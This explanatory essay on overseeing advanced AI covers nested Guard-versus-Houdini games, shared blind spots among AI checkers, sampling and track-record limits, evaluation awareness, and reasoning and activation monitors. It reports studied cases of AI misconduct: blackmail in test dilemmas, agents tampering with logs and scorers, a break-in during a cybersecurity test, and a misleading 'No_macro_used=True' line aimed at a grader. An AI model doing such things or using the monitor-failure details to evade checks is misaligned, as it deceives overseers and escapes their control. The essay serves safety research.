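Engels and colleagues treat each step as a game. A "Houdini" tries to get away with something, and a "Guard", usually a weaker system, tries to stop it. Both have Elo ratings, the measure of skill that chess players use. If the Houdini's rating is D points higher, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)). A Guard with an equal rating wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11.

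These ratings depend on the task as well as on general ability. If hiding a flaw in a short program is harder than finding one, a Guard can hold its own against a more capable Houdini. Suppose that Guards have a 600-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis at one task and no advantage at another, and that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. The target system is 800 points above the trusted one. The overseer can cover this distance in one step or divide it equally, but every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply:

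| Number of steps | Success if Guards have a 600-point advantage | Success if they have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

At the first task, a single step leaves the Guard 200 points behind. With four steps, each Guard is 400 points ahead and wins ten games in 11. With eight steps, each Guard is more likely to win its game, but the chain as a whole is more likely to fail than with four because there are more games to lose. At the second task, the Guard is always behind, so dividing the distance into more steps lowers the chance of success. Engels and colleagues also find that extra steps help when the game favours the Guard, and that one step is best when it favours the Houdini.

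They then had language models play four games and fitted lines relating skill in each role to general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. From these lines they estimated the best achievable success rate for a target 400 points above the trusted system:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
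| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly the enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent is by far the highest rate, but it is close to having no oversight, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

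None of these figures is a forecast for real systems. The models played only single steps, so the rates for longer chains are extrapolations. The Houdinis deceived because their instructions told them to, and the games are simple. In the backdoor game, more capable Houdinis did better mainly because they more often produced a flaw that worked, and their working flaws were no harder to spot. The calculation also assumes that a system becomes a trustworthy Guard once the Guard below it wins. Catching a system in misbehaviour doesn't make it trustworthy, so somebody would still have to correct it and check whether the correction had worked.

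In debate and the wargames, greater general ability helped Guards but hardly helped Houdinis, while in the backdoor game it helped Houdinis more. A laboratory that can choose how to oversee a system should prefer tasks where greater ability mainly helps the Guard.

### Why the misses must differ

A laboratory could also strengthen a single step by using several checkers. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of errors get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

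Now suppose that 5 percent of errors lie in a blind spot that all three checkers share. Each checker still misses 10 percent of errors, and half of those are in the blind spot. Out of 100,000 errors, the three together miss about 5,014, and a fourth checker of the same kind would catch only 13 of these. Someone who tested the checkers one at a time would find the same 10 percent miss rate in both cases.

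*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a formula for two checkers that separates accuracy from overlap. If each checker misses a proportion p of errors and their misses have correlation ρ, the proportion that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 10 percent, that proportion is 1 percent if ρ is 0 and 10 percent if ρ is 1. The blind spot corresponds to a ρ of about 0.47, which gives 5.3 percent.

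With three or more checkers, correlations between pairs are not enough to show how often all the checkers miss the same error. Suppose errors come in four equally common kinds, A to D. In one group, the first checker misses A and B, the second A and C, and the third A and D. In another group, they miss A and B, A and C, and B and C. In both groups, each checker misses half of all errors and any two jointly miss a quarter, just as independent checkers would. But the first group lets through every error of kind A because all three checkers miss it, while in the second group at least one checker catches each error. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and recommends measuring directly how often all the models fail together.

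### How alike the errors are

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will, by chance alone, both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) therefore measures how far two models' agreement exceeds the level expected from their accuracy, counting two different wrong answers as disagreement. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when only models from different developers were compared.

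*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that newer models still share many errors. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. They also all failed on 12.7 percent of graduate-level science questions when they had to answer in their own words. That share was much lower when the questions were multiple choice, perhaps because at least one of the 67 models is likely to guess the right option.

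Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine votes carried as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

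All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, though independent errors would have produced less than one such case. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A laboratory that sent every disagreement to a person would have sent 681 questions and still accepted the 29 wrong answers. Some of the apparent errors may reflect sentences that people also found ambiguous. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

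Similarity also affects the marks one model gives another. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51 percent against 41). Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, since a judge that has the wrong answer will mark the right one as a mistake. This is a problem for nested oversight, where the judge is always weaker than the model it judges.

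Choosing checkers from different developers does little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. That share rose slightly when the researchers used another method to read the activity. In each of Kohli's three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers.

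A laboratory can't assume that two checkers which err independently at one task will do so at another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviation scores on 62 tasks, while several other models clustered around 0.90. But Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair in Kohli's panel, at 0.60, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between their forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The studies used different model versions and measures, so their results may not conflict.

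Even when models make different errors, majority voting can discard the correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. For oversight, investigating every objection is safer than counting votes, provided that the laboratory can handle the false alarms.

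### When agents leave the checking to one another

Checkers can also all miss a problem that any one of them could have found. One cause is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group are less likely to act because each can assume that someone else will.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of AI agents. In one task, Claude models built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders.

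With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

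Another Claude model read the transcripts of the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents on this task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

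Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any part of it. Averaged over the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 32 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team. A safety lead alone raised it by 26 points, though less consistently across models.

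Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and a program can catch more sepsis simply by treating more patients. Still, the remedy is easy to apply, and a laboratory that divides a review among several agents has good reason to make one of them responsible for the whole review. It won't help if the safety lead shares the coders' blind spot, because the lead will then test the finished program and see nothing wrong.

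### The regress of checkers

Suppose a varied group of checkers, with a safety lead, approves the laboratory's successor system. Their approval is a good reason to accept the system only if the laboratory has reason to think they are reliable on such questions. Another checker could examine them, but the laboratory would then need a reason to rely on that checker. Because the laboratory has a limited number of checkers, the chain must either end with one it accepts unchecked or return to one it has already used.

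Philosophers have raised this regress argument against claims to knowledge since antiquity. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, applies it to AI evaluation, arguing that it would take a sharper evaluator to establish the limits of the present one, and that "this regress has no privileged end point". Gumbau Mezquita similarly observes that the top checker in any finite tower is uncertified. That is true, but there may still be good reasons to trust it, such as a long record of correct verdicts. The argument proves that an overseer must accept something without a further check, but it does not establish how well supported that thing can be.

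One reply is that no checker has to come last, because varied checkers can support one another like the crossing words in a crossword. Suppose two checkers are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, they are right 94 percent of the time when they agree. If one is a copy of the other, their agreement adds nothing and the figure stays at 80 percent. If both guess at random, it is 50 percent. Agreement therefore does provide support, but how much depends on how accurate and independent the checkers are, and their agreement can't establish either.

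Consistency tests can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. For typical pairs of models, up to 37 percent of the claims both accepted were false, depending on the dataset, and contradictions alone could establish a shared error rate of up to 11 percent. But if both models accept that 61 is larger and reject that it is smaller, their answers are consistent and wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish such cases from correct agreement using the verdicts alone.

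According to Mahran's theory, a new checker helps only if it can tell apart cases that all the existing ones confuse. One checker might distinguish real sensor faults from invented ones but miss a misused statistical test, while another might catch the misused test but be unable to read the sensor logs. Together they could review the agent's analysis better than either alone. Adding ten more checkers that can only assess statistics wouldn't help, because none of them could read the logs either. The checkers therefore support each other best when the laboratory knows what each one can distinguish, which it has to learn from cases where it already has the answer.

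Another reply is that the series can end safely with a very simple checker. This works for a proof kernel, which decides exactly the question at issue, but a very simple checker can't decide most questions about the agent's work. For example, a 20-line program could confirm that the sensor log has a "fault" entry for each of the 40 cases the agent left out. Anyone could check the program, but it would not reveal whether the faults were real.

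Nested oversight has the same difficulty at its first step. People may understand the weakest Guard very well and still not know whether it can recognise misconduct by a stronger system. Mahran points out that a pass does not show whether the evaluator was capable enough to judge. To find out, the laboratory would have to test the Guard on examples of misconduct that the laboratory had identified some other way, and it has no such examples from a successor that does not yet exist.

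## Judging unchecked work from samples, track records and tests

A chain of AI checkers has to end with one that the laboratory accepts without a further check, usually because it has done well so far. People reason the same way about the research agent when they conclude that, because its code has worked all year, the next change will probably work too, even if nobody reads it. The strength of this reasoning depends on how many results people checked, how they chose them, and how closely the unchecked work resembles the checked work.

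### Random samples

Suppose the agent made 12,000 changes to the laboratory's software last year. The engineers pick 300 at random, study each one thoroughly and find no serious fault.

If a proportion p of the changes are faulty, the chance that n random picks include no faulty ones is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 percent and n at 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. If 1 percent or more of the changes were faulty, the engineers would have had less than a one in 20 chance of drawing a sample with no faults. Statisticians would say, with 95 percent confidence, that the fault rate is below 1 percent.

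Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This "rule of three" makes the cost of confidence easy to work out:

| Random checks, all clean | Upper limit on the fault rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Two engineers who can properly review 90 changes a week would need more than six years for 30,000 checks. They would also have to find no faults, because a single fault in n checks raises the upper limit on the fault rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

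The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they look at. Reviewers who caught only 44 percent of faults, like the experts in *EduPanel*, would need about 68,000 clean checks to reach the same limit. If reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of fault at all, no number of checks will reveal it.

Random sampling doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. If the engineers choose the sample after the agent has finished, and the agent cannot predict their choice, it cannot save its best work for the changes they will read. But sampling is a poor defence against a rare, deliberate act. If the agent sabotaged one of its 12,000 changes, a random sample of 300 would have only a 2.5 percent chance of including it. The engineers would do better to read every change to the most important code and sample the rest.

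### Track records

The engineers drew the 300 changes at random from last year's 12,000, so the sample is a fair guide to that year's work. It could not include any of next year's changes, so to use the agent's record as a forecast, the laboratory must also assume that the agent, its tasks and its surroundings will stay much the same.

A clean record supports less than people may expect. Suppose someone starts with no idea of the agent's fault rate and treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n clean results, the chance that the next m will all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), a formula that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. After 1,000 clean results, the next one has a 99.9 percent chance of being clean, but the next 1,000 have only about a 50 percent chance of all being clean. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since few people would think a fault rate of 90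 percent as likely as one of 1 percent. A laboratory with good reason to expect a low rate can be more confident, but its confidence then depends partly on that reason and not on the record alone.

Faults may also arrive together. An agent might handle ordinary sensor logs perfectly and misread every log after a change of format. A thousand clean results from before the change would be only weak evidence about what happens after it. (The philosopher Duncan Pritchard distinguishes a source that is usually right from one that could not easily have been wrong, and a clean record is mainly evidence of the former.)

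New evidence can also change how people judge a track record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in evaluations.

### Tasks that nobody can check

Suppose people can check 80 percent of the agent's tasks, and a large random sample of these puts their fault rate below 1 percent. The other 20 percent could all be faulty, which would make the overall fault rate almost 21 percent. A bigger sample of the checkable tasks would hardly change this figure.

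Tasks that can't be checked tend to be harder, vaguer or slower to show results than those that can, and these differences probably affect how well the agent does them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives several examples in the sixth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* An AI system may take many complicated actions in a field its overseers don't understand. A task may last many months or need very expensive equipment, so developers can try it a few times but not often enough to train on it. Nobody can yet observe how a system would behave after an event that hasn't happened, such as the discovery of a cure for cancer.

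Training can widen the difference. If the laboratory rewards the agent for analyses that satisfy the statistician, the agent may learn to do sound analysis, or it may learn to do whatever satisfies her. Both habits produce the same results on every analysis she can judge properly, but different results on the advice about a successor, where an answer can be convincing without being sound.

### Learning from weak teachers and easy questions

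Researchers can study this problem with questions whose answers they know but withhold during training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than this teacher, which it could not have done by simply copying the teacher's answers. With a method that encouraged it to keep its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5.

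Ordinary training on the weak teacher's answers worked far worse for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. It closed only about a tenth of the performance gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. This matters for oversight because judging replies is closer to judging advice than most of the language tasks were.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The models had probably already learned the relevant knowledge from the text they were first trained on, so the easy questions mainly taught them to use it.

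Both results are encouraging, but they concern old models and questions that people could answer. Burns and colleagues warned that their models' training text may have included examples of people doing similar tasks, and that no such examples will exist for superhuman abilities. They also warned that a very capable model may be better at imitating its teacher's errors. Predicting how a system will do on questions that no person can answer still requires extrapolating from questions that people can answer.

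By 2026, AI systems were doing some of this research themselves. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which Anthropic had Claude look for good ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its rules (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*).

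The agents' best methods reduced the behaviour they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to long simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, and contrast them with harder problems such as scalable oversight, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors through. Their results are therefore good evidence that an improvement can carry over from one measurable setting to another, but weaker evidence about settings that nobody can measure.

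### Good behaviour that carries over, and good behaviour that does not

The same question arises for a system's conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. For example, the model may learn that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The researchers mostly used older Claude models, whose initial training ended before Anthropic publicly described these dilemmas.

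The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training a model on thousands of very similar dilemmas in which an AI assistant resisted the temptation. This worked surprisingly badly, but adding the assistant's ethical reasons to the examples worked much better. They then tried a different kind of example, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

| What the model was trained on | Misbehaviour on the test dilemmas |
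|---|---|
| No extra examples | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant resists | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much material of that kind | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | about zero |

The advice examples contained about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas. A model trained on the advice examples also did best on a separate, broader audit of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the advice made a big difference. The misbehaviour rate was 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for it.

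Training on documents about those principles and on stories of AI systems behaving well also generalized, lowering the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training directly on imitations of the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Anthropic had used such imitations in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the imitations. A laboratory that trains a system on its own safety test may therefore get a better score but lose much of its ability to detect the problem.

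The study also shows how hard it can be to know which situations resemble each other. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude, a detail most people would think irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model partly dropped the character its safety training had given it and fell back on what it had absorbed from fiction about AI. The engineers may therefore think they have tested the agent on every kind of task it will meet, but have overlooked a difference that affects its behaviour.

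These successes don't show that good conduct now generalises reliably. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of another Anthropic team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier study, which found both good and bad methods. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own. The laboratory can choose training methods whose effects have generalised before, but it needs a new test to find out whether they have done so again, and some situations can't be tested.

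### When a trial would be too dangerous

Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether the agent would copy itself to outside computers if it had the chance. The engineers would have to give it a real chance to see what it did, and if it copied itself, they might not be able to get the copy back.

Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test an AI system in situations where the worst it can do is tolerable, then depend on it to behave well in situations where it could do catastrophic harm. They can't test it directly in those situations without risking that harm, and after a full loss of control they could not correct the mistake and try again.

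The sampling formulas are little help here. If the laboratory could tolerate only a one in a million chance of disaster each time the agent had an opportunity to escape, it would need about 3 million clean trials, and any one of them could end in disaster. Engineers can run as many harmless imitations as they like, but an imitation offers no real chance of escape, and that is the most important difference when testing a system that would try to escape.

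Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. People landed on the moon without first rehearsing the whole landing there. Carlsmith is also confident that "my best friend Bob" would not commit murder given the chance, though Bob may never have had one. And an AI system needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually encounter, which is much less demanding than behaving well in every possible one.

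An advanced AI system is harder to judge than Bob for several reasons. Overseers may misjudge its behaviour even in safe situations, and even when they can judge its behaviour, they may be unable to produce the behaviour they want. Its internal workings are hard to understand, and it may be trying to mislead them. There are also fewer safe tests as the system becomes more capable. A system that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on ordinary computers, and one very good at manipulation may be dangerous to talk to. Success on one occasion is useful evidence, but it doesn't test how the system will behave in a new kind of dangerous situation.

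Carlsmith breaks the task into parts. Developers first get the system to follow instructions in safe situations, which requires judging its behaviour accurately. They make sure that it isn't faking this good behaviour. They then study what else might change when it moves to dangerous situations, and check that their instructions forbid the harm they fear. This organises the problem, but Carlsmith does not present it as a solution.

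The most practical idea in it is to study similar transitions that are safe. For example, the laboratory could train the agent only on tasks where cheating would gain it almost nothing, then see whether it stays honest as the gain increases in small steps. If its conduct worsened at each step, the engineers would have a strong reason to keep it away from real opportunities to cheat. If its conduct stayed the same, they would have some evidence that the stakes do not affect it, at least over the range they tested.

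Samples, track records and tests are a reliable guide to unchecked work only if the agent is not faking good behaviour. Carlsmith argues that developers can tolerate some errors in judging ordinary behaviour, because a system that learns to cheat on its tasks may still not want to seize power, but far fewer in judging whether the system is misleading them. A system that is waiting for a real opportunity has a reason to pass every test the laboratory sets.

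### Recognising a test

Even a system with no such plan may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, and measurements from 2026 suggest that leading models often think this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, describes how Anthropic looked for this effect in records of simulated conversations. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each record, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice.

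| Model | Records scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, that model privately considered the possibility in about 29 percent of records. Considering the possibility is a lower bar than letting it shape a choice, so this figure is not comparable with those in the table. The model showed clear signs of awareness that it did not voice in 6.5 percent of its turns, and voiced a suspicion in 1.1 percent. An overseer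 who read only what the model wrote would have missed most of the clear cases.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, and its overseers discard the 43 percent in which its awareness of being tested shaped a choice. That leaves 1,710 clean tests and raises the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour only from roughly 0.1 to 0.18 percent. The loss is small if the model recognises tests at random, but it probably recognises the most dramatic ones most easily, such as those that offer a secret chance to escape. The remaining tests may be mainly about everyday matters, and even thousands of them would reveal little about how the model treats an opportunity to escape.

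A model could say that it suspects a test and then behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. To judge how far to trust a clean score, an overseer needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour and in which direction. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of either.

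An earlier experiment suggests that the effect can be large enough to matter. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) discusses how an Anthropic team altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weaken its awareness of being tested. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in the test before the alteration, but misbehaved about 8 percent of the time afterwards. The alteration could have affected the model in other ways, so 8 percent is not necessarily its rate in real use, but the original score of zero was clearly too reassuring. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of its blackmail test, which may have taught the model what such tests look like.

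Laboratories can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work. These tests also have to stay convincing as models improve, and Anthropic's newest model recognised tests more often than its predecessors did. A laboratory could instead try to make the agent treat real work as a possible test. That would help as long as the agent could not tell tests from real work, but it might recognise some opportunities as real because they were too large for any laboratory to plausibly stage.

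A test is also unreliable evidence if the tested system can influence how people run or score it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity test tried to trick the automatic scorer and tamper with the records of their actions. Before counting any passes, a laboratory must therefore make sure the agent can't interfere with the scoring or the records.

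### Judging people on similar evidence

People routinely accept this sort of evidence about one another. Nobody can read a surgeon's mind or see how a treasurer would behave with a much larger sum. A hospital watches a new surgeon's early operations and then lets the surgeon work alone, and this seems reasonable. Demanding more from an AI system might just be prejudice against machines.

As with people, judging an AI system means inferring future conduct from past conduct, and the system may know that someone is watching. But Carlsmith argues that AI systems are in some ways much easier to study. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics rightly limits them. Developers can put the same model in a huge variety of situations, change one detail at a time and repeat the test after each stage of training. They can use other AI systems to run the tests, and they can directly shape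 the model's character and look inside it to some extent. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to reach a point where one could trust a roughly human-level AI system more than a human to turn down a chance to take over the world.

Some alignment researchers already think well of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered it a close call whether the values of Claude 3 Opus, if fully thought through, would be better than those of a median human, but would probably have picked Claude. In the same post, Hubinger remains "very worried" about the alignment of future systems.

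The hospital, however, knows more than the surgeon's results. Suppose it supervises 50 operations and none goes seriously wrong. By the rule of three, the surgeon's failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, which would be alarming for a routine operation. The hospital is satisfied because it also knows how thousands of earlier surgeons, who had similar training and passed similar supervision, behaved once they worked unsupervised. It also knows a good deal about people in general, including what tempts them and how they usually behave when tired or frightened.

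A new AI system has no track record of its own, so the nearest equivalent is the record of earlier systems. That record is some evidence, especially if the developers trained the new system in much the same way. But the name experiment suggests that our sense of which situations are alike, though fairly reliable for judging people, may mislead us about models. The new system may also be the first that is able to do what its overseers fear. If so, the fact that earlier systems didn't do it is no evidence that the new one would refuse.

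The consequences of misjudging a person and misjudging an AI system also differ. A hospital that misjudges one surgeon can stop that surgeon from operating, and its other surgeons probably don't have the same fault. A laboratory may run thousands of copies of one agent, all with the same weakness. People also rarely have the opportunity to do irreversible harm to everyone, partly because others of similar ability can usually stop them. Few people would give even a human they trust the option to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith distinguishes between trusting an AI system as much as one would trust a human and trusting it enough to give it that option, and says the second is what ultimately matters.

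The comparison with people is fair enough for most of the agent's code changes. The engineers can sample the work, the changes they check are much like the ones they don't, and they can usually undo a mistake. The comparison holds less well for the agent's advice on training a successor, because nobody can draw a random sample of similar advice with known outcomes, and a bad decision might be impossible to reverse. A thousand good code changes are some evidence that the advice is good too, but to rely on that evidence, the laboratory has to trust that the agent works as carefully and honestly where no one can check as it did where someone could.

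## Reading a system's reasoning and internal activity

The statistician could not tell from the finished analysis why the agent had left out 40 cases, because the analysis could be the same whether or not the exclusion was honest. Seeing the order in which the agent worked would help her judge. If it marked the faulty sensors before it calculated any results, the exclusion was probably honest. If it looked for faults only after calculating a disappointing result from all the cases, she would have good reason to object.

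Checks on how a system produced an output are most promising when the output itself is hardest to judge. Nobody can test the agent's advice about a successor in advance. But if the agent noticed a danger and decided not to mention it, that decision may have left a trace in the text it wrote while working or in its internal computations. Such a trace would be direct evidence about the agent's candour, whereas a track record provides only indirect evidence. It would be weaker evidence about whether the advice is right, because an agent can sincerely believe that a dangerous successor is safe. In that case, even a perfect reading of the agent would find only an honest mistake.

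### Monitoring written reasoning

Leading models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in text known as a chain of thought. A monitor searches this text for signs that the model is cheating, hiding something or exceeding its instructions. According to miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents worked as follows in March 2026:

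1. When an agent finished a session, the monitor received the whole record, including the agent's reasoning, its messages, its commands to other software and the results.
2. Within 30 minutes, another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the record at its maximum reasoning effort.
3. The reviewer flagged suspicious interactions and sorted them by type and severity.
4. People looked only at the flagged interactions.

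This review covered more than 99.9 percent of the internal coding traffic. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed several layers of monitoring: tools that classify internal activity, then the reviewing model, followed by an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

The case for such monitoring rests partly on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is the company's own and was made in hindsight, but it suggests that the agents' written reasoning contained enough to warn of the break-in.

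The same incident exposed a weakness, because the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Henry cites METR's finding that about 7 percent of the records it evaluated contained successful alterations. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

A model can also leave its reasoning unwritten. It may need to write down the steps of a hard problem, as a person does when multiplying two long numbers, but it can think something as short as "the grader won't notice" without writing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task that Claude Mythos Preview had to complete without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its program. Nothing it wrote mentioned a plan to deceive anyone. A reading of its internal activity suggested that it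 was thinking about a grader and intended the line to mislead the grader.

### Classifying and translating internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every word or fragment of a word. A probe is the simplest tool for classifying them. To build one that detects cheating, engineers collect activations from cases where the model cheated and cases where it did not. They then choose a weight for each number in the list so that the weighted sum tends to be high when the model cheats and low when it doesn't. While the model works, a computer calculates this sum and raises an alarm if it passes a threshold. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it quickly enough for real-time use.

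A probe answers only the question its engineers built it for, and they need examples of the behaviour they fear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a more open-ended tool, the natural language autoencoder, which uses two further copies of the model:

1. Researchers record an activation from the model they want to study.
2. The first copy receives this activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
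3. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original list of numbers.
4. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and makes the second copy better at reconstructing.

The researchers score the reconstructions by dividing their average squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the result from 1. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. The copies score between 0.3 and 0.4 after first practising on summaries of texts, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after further training. Even good descriptions therefore leave 20 to 40 percent of the variation unexplained, and nobody knows whether the missing part matters for safety.

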